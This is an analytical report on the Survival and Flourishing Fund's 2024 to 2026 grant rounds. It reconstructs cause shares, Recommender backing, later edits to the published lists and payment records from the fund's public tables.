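SFF named twelve different people as Recommenders in the 2024 and 2025 rounds, three of whom served in both. Only Mowshowitz and Todd are known to have published accounts of their choices. That makes two of the twelve Recommenders in 2024 and one of the twelve in 2025. The other ten may have discussed the rounds in interviews or comments that are harder to find:

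- Main Track: Scott Alexander and Deger Turan in 2024; Malo Bourgon, Nate Soares, Nathan Labenz and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2025
- Freedom Track: Nell Watson in both years
- Fairness Track: Irene Solaiman in both years; Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Bálint Gyevnár in 2025

No account of the 2026 round is known either. The only reason given for not publishing an account is that Mowshowitz lacked time for a new edition.

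The largest gap in the Recommenders' public explanations is the Fairness Track. Mowshowitz and Todd barely discuss the university labs and public-interest groups that the track supported almost alone in 2024, so readers have no Recommender's reasons for those grants. SFF named all three Fairness Recommenders in 2025, and any of them could explain their part in that year's grants.

Mowshowitz passes on a few opinions from unnamed colleagues. One with a background in technical standards was impressed by the AI Standards Lab, which helps write safety standards, and another thought well of PIBBSS in 2024. These remarks show that a project had support beyond his own, but not whether that support led to funding.

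Applicants may know more than the public, since Mowshowitz says organisations receive feedback before SFF announces and pays the grants. They could publish this feedback, including criticism that a Recommender would prefer not to make in public. Neither Mowshowitz nor Todd quotes any of it, and no organisation is known to have published the feedback it received in these rounds.

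## What outsiders can reconstruct from the published lists

Few Recommenders write about their choices, so outsiders mostly have to work from the tables. The arithmetic is easy, but knowing what a row represents is harder, and some rows change after SFF publishes them.

### Which causes received the money

After the 2025 round, someone who follows the fund took a brief look at the recipients' websites, sorted 89 organisations by cause and posted the totals online:

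| Cause | Minimum, $ million | Maximum, $ million | Best estimate, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 28.17 | 30.62 | 29.40 | 85.9% |
| Biosecurity | 2.25 | 2.88 | 2.57 | 7.5% |
| Other global catastrophic risks | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.5% |
| Various | 1.32 | 2.89 | 2.11 | 6.2% |

The analyst gave each organisation one or two cause labels. The minimum for a cause counts only organisations that the analyst was confident worked mainly on it. The maximum adds the full amount for every organisation that had the cause as one of two labels. The best estimate is halfway between, which is the same as splitting each two-label organisation's money equally between its two causes.

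The four minimums add up to $31.78 million out of $34.23 million. The remaining $2.46 million is in doubt because it went to organisations with two labels. The gap between AI's minimum and maximum is also $2.46 million, so AI was one of the two labels every time. AI's share must be between 82% and 90%, unless some of the single labels are wrong.

The post doesn't list the labels, but a reader can guess some of them. The recommendations for SecureBio and SecureDNA add up to exactly the biosecurity minimum, so two projects with the same receiving charity make up most of that category. Neither project had a Matching Pledge. If nobody had claimed any of the round's pledges, their share of the money would have risen from 6.6% to about 9%. The analyst's total is $103,000 lower than the sum of the rows in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table. The analyst may have missed Forethought Research,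 which is listed for exactly that amount.

A single label for each organisation doesn't reveal how it spends the money. AI's 86% share includes METR's tests of models, Tarbell's training of journalists and the work of several think tanks, so it doesn't show the balance between research and policy. The stated purposes don't help, because nearly all the grants are for general support. AI's share also depends on debatable labels. Lightcone, for example, runs a discussion forum that covers much more than AI, and reclassifying its $1,311,000 would change the share by almost four percentage points.

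The analyst's impression was that AI had taken a growing share of SFF's money, though without having studied earlier years as closely. An unsigned public spreadsheet of the 2024 round allows a rough comparison. It is probably by the same person, who mentions a shallower analysis of that year, and its column of causes is headed "Topic (Guessed)". Its total for AI is $14.99 million, or 71% of the $21.06 million it lists as distributed. The labels on the individual rows give a wider range:

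| Label in the 2024 spreadsheet | $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.97 | 62% |
| AI together with another topic, or AI with a question mark | 2.28 | 11% |
| Other topics | 3.66 | 17% |
| Blank, or only a question mark | 2.16 | 10% |

The blank rows include MIRI and ACS, both AI safety groups. Depending on what the unlabelled organisations do, AI's share in 2024 was between 62% and 83%. The top of that range just reaches the bottom of the 2025 range, so better labelling could account for much of the apparent rise from 71% to 86%.

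Even a real rise wouldn't prove that the Recommenders had lost interest in other causes. The analyst noticed that many earlier grantees had turned to AI in the last year or two, and so considered only their recent work. When an organisation changes its subject, its whole grant moves to another category, even if the same people support it for the same reasons.

A new donor can also change the pattern. ALLFED, which prepares for global food shortages, received a recommendation of only $30,000 in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list shows $673,000 for ALLFED, including $562,000 from Moskovitz.

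### Who backed a grant

The Track columns set a lower limit on how much one person must have directed. If three people together gave an organisation $300,000, at least one of them gave $100,000 or more. The limit is the column's amount divided by the number of Recommenders in the Track:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Track and amount | Recommenders in the Track | Of whom named | Largest individual share was at least |
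|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Freedom, $1,561,000 | 3 | 2 | $520,000 |
| Lightcone | Main, $1,245,000 | 6 | 4 | $208,000 |
| GovAI | Fairness, $318,000 | 3 | 3 | $106,000 |

The Fairness Track is the easiest to interpret because all three members let SFF publish their names. At least one of Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Bálint Gyevnár and Irene Solaiman must have supported GovAI. Outsiders can't conclude that either of the two named Freedom Recommenders supported MIRI, because the anonymous third member could have directed the whole $1,561,000. The method also assumes that Tallinn's final adjustments didn't create or greatly enlarge the amount in the column.

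MIRI's row is the most likely to make a reader suspicious, because MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, and its president, Nate Soares, were both in the Main Track. SFF's 2025 announcement doesn't mention conflicts of interest, so readers can't tell from it whether the 2021 rule on standing aside still applied.

The table is reassuring whether or not the rule applied. If it did, the Main Track's $46,000 for MIRI came from its other four members. Otherwise, Bourgon and Soares could have directed at most $46,000 between them to MIRI, their own employer. They could also have helped MIRI indirectly by freeing up a colleague's money, but the table shows no sign that they did.

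The difference between the two Tracks has several innocent explanations besides recusal. The Freedom Recommenders may have funded MIRI early in the sequence of turns, which would have made further funding for MIRI less valuable to everyone else. The other Main Track members may have preferred different applicants. MIRI had also agreed to take most of its money as a Matching Pledge, and the boost for matching could have mattered more to someone who already ranked MIRI highly.

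The Synthetic Mean Recommender gave MIRI nothing. SFF doesn't explain how the average treats Recommenders who have recused themselves. If it counts two recused Recommenders out of twelve as zeros, the applicant's average curve is a sixth lower than if it leaves them out. This could disadvantage applicants who have connections to the panel.

In another row, the Eisenstat Research Program received a recommendation of $593,000, including $251,000 from the Main Track, and MIRI was to receive half the money on its behalf. Outsiders can't tell from the 2021 account whether the program's connection to MIRI counted as a conflict for Bourgon and Soares, or whether their colleagues saw MIRI as merely handling the payment. The table lists the receiving charities but not who took part in the decision.

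### How widely the Recommenders agreed

Of the 88 rows in the 2025 table, 30 have money from only one of the four columns:

| Only source | Rows | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom Track | 17 | 1.82 |
| Main Track | 10 | 2.19 |
| Fairness Track | 3 | 0.51 |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 4.52 |

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 table, 34% of the rows had a single source, and they accounted for 13% of the money. In the 2024 table, 39 of the 80 rows (49%) had a single source, and they accounted for 35% of the money. The Recommenders appear to have agreed much more in 2025.

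The result depends heavily on what counts as support. The count excludes EthicsNet Creed.Space, for example, because SFF lists $1,000 for it from the Fairness Track as well as $79,000 from the Freedom Track. Another 16 organisations got at least 90% of their money from one column. Including them raises the total to 46 rows and 42% of the money. MIRI, Lightcone, SecureDNA and PIBBSS are in this larger group.

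An organisation with a single listed source may have had several supporters. For example, all six Main Track members could have contributed to SecureBio's $754,000. An organisation with money from two Tracks had at least two human supporters, unless Tallinn added either amount himself. In 2025, 55 of the 88 organisations had money from at least two Tracks, but this doesn't show what the other ten Recommenders thought.

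A project that received money from every column was not necessarily popular. Six organisations, including METR, FAR AI and Forethought Research, received money from all three Tracks and the average. The Freedom Track provided only $10,000 of FAR AI's $919,000.

The average also depends on how much an applicant has already received, so it measures consensus less well than it appears to. After the Freedom Track had given MIRI over $1.5 million, the average value of MIRI's next dollar may have dropped below that of other applicants, however many Recommenders wanted to fund the first $100,000. A zero in that column can therefore mean either that few Recommenders liked an organisation or that it already had enough. To tell these apart, a reader would need to know how much each Recommender valued the first dollar, before any money was allocated.

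### Rows that change after publication

The unsigned 2024 spreadsheet is also useful as a record of what SFF's list apparently looked like earlier. It has 89 rows, and SFF's later page has 80. Four of the recipients reappear under other names, with the same amount from each Track:

| Earlier name | Later name | Amount | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra Research | AI Futures Project | $505,000 | The project changed its name |
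| Players Philanthropy Fund | Tarbell Fellowship | $520,000 | SFF replaced the fiscal sponsor's name with the project's |
| Cornell University | University of California, Berkeley, for Professor Emma Pierson | $365,000 | The researcher changed universities |
| European Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Legal Safety Lab | $29,000 | The organisation changed its name |

The Track amounts make these matches nearly certain. For instance, Cassandra Research and the AI Futures Project both have $71,000 from the Main Track, $352,000 from the Freedom Track and $82,000 from the average. The Tarbell row also shows how one weak inference can make another wrong. The spreadsheet's author saw only the name of a fiscal sponsor and guessed "Other", so $520,000 for journalism about AI didn't count towards AI.

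Ten rows, with recommendations of $896,000, disappeared:

| Missing from the later list | Recommendation | Speculation Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Global Priorities Institute, University of Oxford | $252,000 | None |
| AI Commercialization Risks and Disclosures Program | $244,000 | $10,000 |
| Atlas Computing Institute | $184,000 | $795,000 |
| The AI Disaster Prevention Lab | $122,000 | $240,000 |
| PIBBSS | $49,000 | $240,000 |
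| Five others | $45,000 | $110,000 |

Lightcone appears only in the later version, with $513,500. SFF now gives the round's total as $19.01 million, which matches these edits ($19.392 million minus $896,000 plus $513,500). The announcement doesn't mention that the total changed.

SFF gave only general explanations. It warned that some grants might not happen if Tallinn found them logistically difficult, which might fit the Global Priorities Institute. The institute had no Speculation Grant, so it may have received nothing from the round. SFF also warned that other grants might join the list once their details were clearer, which fits Lightcone.

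Eight of the ten missing organisations had Speculation Grants larger than their recommendations, so SFF had nothing more to pay them. It may have removed them for that reason, but seven others in the same position are still on the list. Atlas can't have fallen far out of favour, because Tallinn and Moskovitz together gave it $2,776,000 in 2026.

The deletions matter for judging the Speculators. SFF reports that Speculation Grants exceeded the 2024 recommendations by $0.85 million. The eight organisations missing from the later list add another $0.99 million, including $611,000 for Atlas, the largest excess of the round. Someone who used only that list would miss more than half of the total excess.

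The older version also supplies figures missing from the record for PIBBSS. In 2024, the Main Track recommended $49,000 for it and the Freedom Track recommended nothing.

SFF says that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a Speculation Grant, but only 89% of the rows in its later 2024 list show one. The spreadsheet also resolves this discrepancy, since 88 of 89 have one there. Nine organisations, including Brown University's AI governance lab and the AI Objectives Institute, have small Speculation Grants in the spreadsheet but none on SFF's page. SFF may have cancelled these grants and paid the full recommendation at the end of the round.

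These edits continue. The Open Memetics Institute, listed with $100,000 in the 2025 announcement, is now called Epistemic Garden in the cumulative list. Two late-2026 copies of that list, both from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, give different receiving charities for a research project called the Agent Foundations Field Network. One gives Principles of Intelligence, and the other gives the Beacon Institute for Global Catastrophic Risk. Adding up grants by receiving charity would produce different totals from the two copies, so it is safest to save a dated copy before starting.

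### Checking whether the money arrived

SFF says it sometimes processes grants through donor-advised funds other than its own, and Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate, seems to have handled many of the 2024 grants. Kindora, a website that collects funders' records, lists Founders Pledge payments of $1,096,000 to the Center for AI Safety, $584,000 to MATS and $184,000 to METR. Each is exactly the 2024 recommendation minus the Speculation Grant. More than a dozen other payees match too, some only when several projects are added together. For example, Rethink Priorities' $520,000 equals the total remaining for the four projects whose money it received. Brown University got its full $326,000, which supports the idea that SFF had cancelled Brown's Speculation Grant. The matching payments total about $7.1 million, nearly half of the $15.02 million that SFF still had to distribute.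 Palisade is an exception, with $726,000 instead of the expected $356,000, perhaps because another donor also used Founders Pledge. The matches are good evidence of payment but not proof, because Kindora's list is a copy and doesn't name the donors. ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* confirms from the charity's 2024 tax filing that Founders Pledge ran a donor-advised fund, but doesn't list the grants. The dates also conflict, since Kindora puts the payments in 2025 while Grantable's *Founders Pledge Inc* assigns the largest to the 2024 filing.

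### What no method recovers

| Missing information | Closest public substitute | Its main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applications | The list of what a larger budget would have funded | Includes only a few organisations that got nothing |
| Each Recommender's curves | Track totals and Recommenders' posts | Totals combine several people, and ratings in the posts aren't curves |
| Tallinn's final adjustments | The 2023 grant to Tegmark's group | A single case |
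| Reasons for grants | Mowshowitz's and Todd's posts | Two people's opinions |
| Later results | Recipients' own reports | Recipients choose what to report, and general support is hard to link to a result |

The lists omit rejected applicants, so it is hard to tell why an organisation is missing. MIRI had one of the largest recommendations of 2025 and has no grant of its own in the 2026 list, although it receives money for two other projects. It may not have applied, or the Recommenders may have turned it down. The success rate is also uncertain. Mowshowitz had well over 100 applications to evaluate in 2024, and 89 organisations appear in the earlier version of the results, so most applications that reached the panel may have received something. The number that never reached the panel because no Speculator was interested is unknown.

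Tallinn's adjustments have left almost no trace. If he had changed a total by hand without changing the Track amounts, they would no longer add up to it, but in all 88 rows of the 2025 table they do, to within $1,000. Either he changed little, or SFF applied his changes to the Track amounts as well. One row looks as if someone set its total deliberately. The Millennium Project's recommendation of $15,950 is the only total that isn't a whole number of thousands, and it exactly equals the project's Speculation Grant. The software might also have produced this total if the project had asked for exactly that amount.

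These gaps prevent anyone outside from estimating a grant's counterfactual effect, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. SecureBio's $754,000 in 2025 is a convenient example because none of it depended on matching donations. Suppose that, without this grant, other donors would have given SecureBio $500,000 more. Tallinn's money then added only $254,000 to its budget, and it left the other donors with $500,000 to spend elsewhere. Tallinn, meanwhile, would have had $754,000 for other applicants. So

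effect = value of the extra $254,000 at SecureBio + value of what the other donors did with $500,000 − value of what Tallinn would have done with $754,000

The two sides involve the same amount of money, since $254,000 plus $500,000 is $754,000. The effect depends only on how much better one use of the money was than another, and the grant lists contain no information about that.

SFF could estimate part of the last term. Its software can remove SecureBio from the round and recalculate the grants from the same curves, but someone would still have to judge how valuable those grants were. SFF could also simulate the 2026 round without Moskovitz to see which of his grants Tallinn would have made anyway. For example, Moskovitz gave $1,000,000 to a project called Dovetail and Tallinn gave $19,000, but a reader can't tell from those numbers whether Dovetail would have received much less if Tallinn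 had been the only donor. The middle term is harder to estimate, even for SFF, because it depends on donors outside the round.

Researchers could avoid some of this guesswork by comparing organisations that barely received funding with others that barely missed it. If the two groups were alike in other ways, a later difference in their work would be evidence of what the money did. The S-process is well suited to this because its curves show how close each applicant came to being funded. But outsiders don't have the curves, and they know of only a few near misses, from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list for other donors. One of these, Non-Trivial Ventures, received a recommendation of $315,000 in the next round, so it could have served as an unfunded comparison for only about a year.
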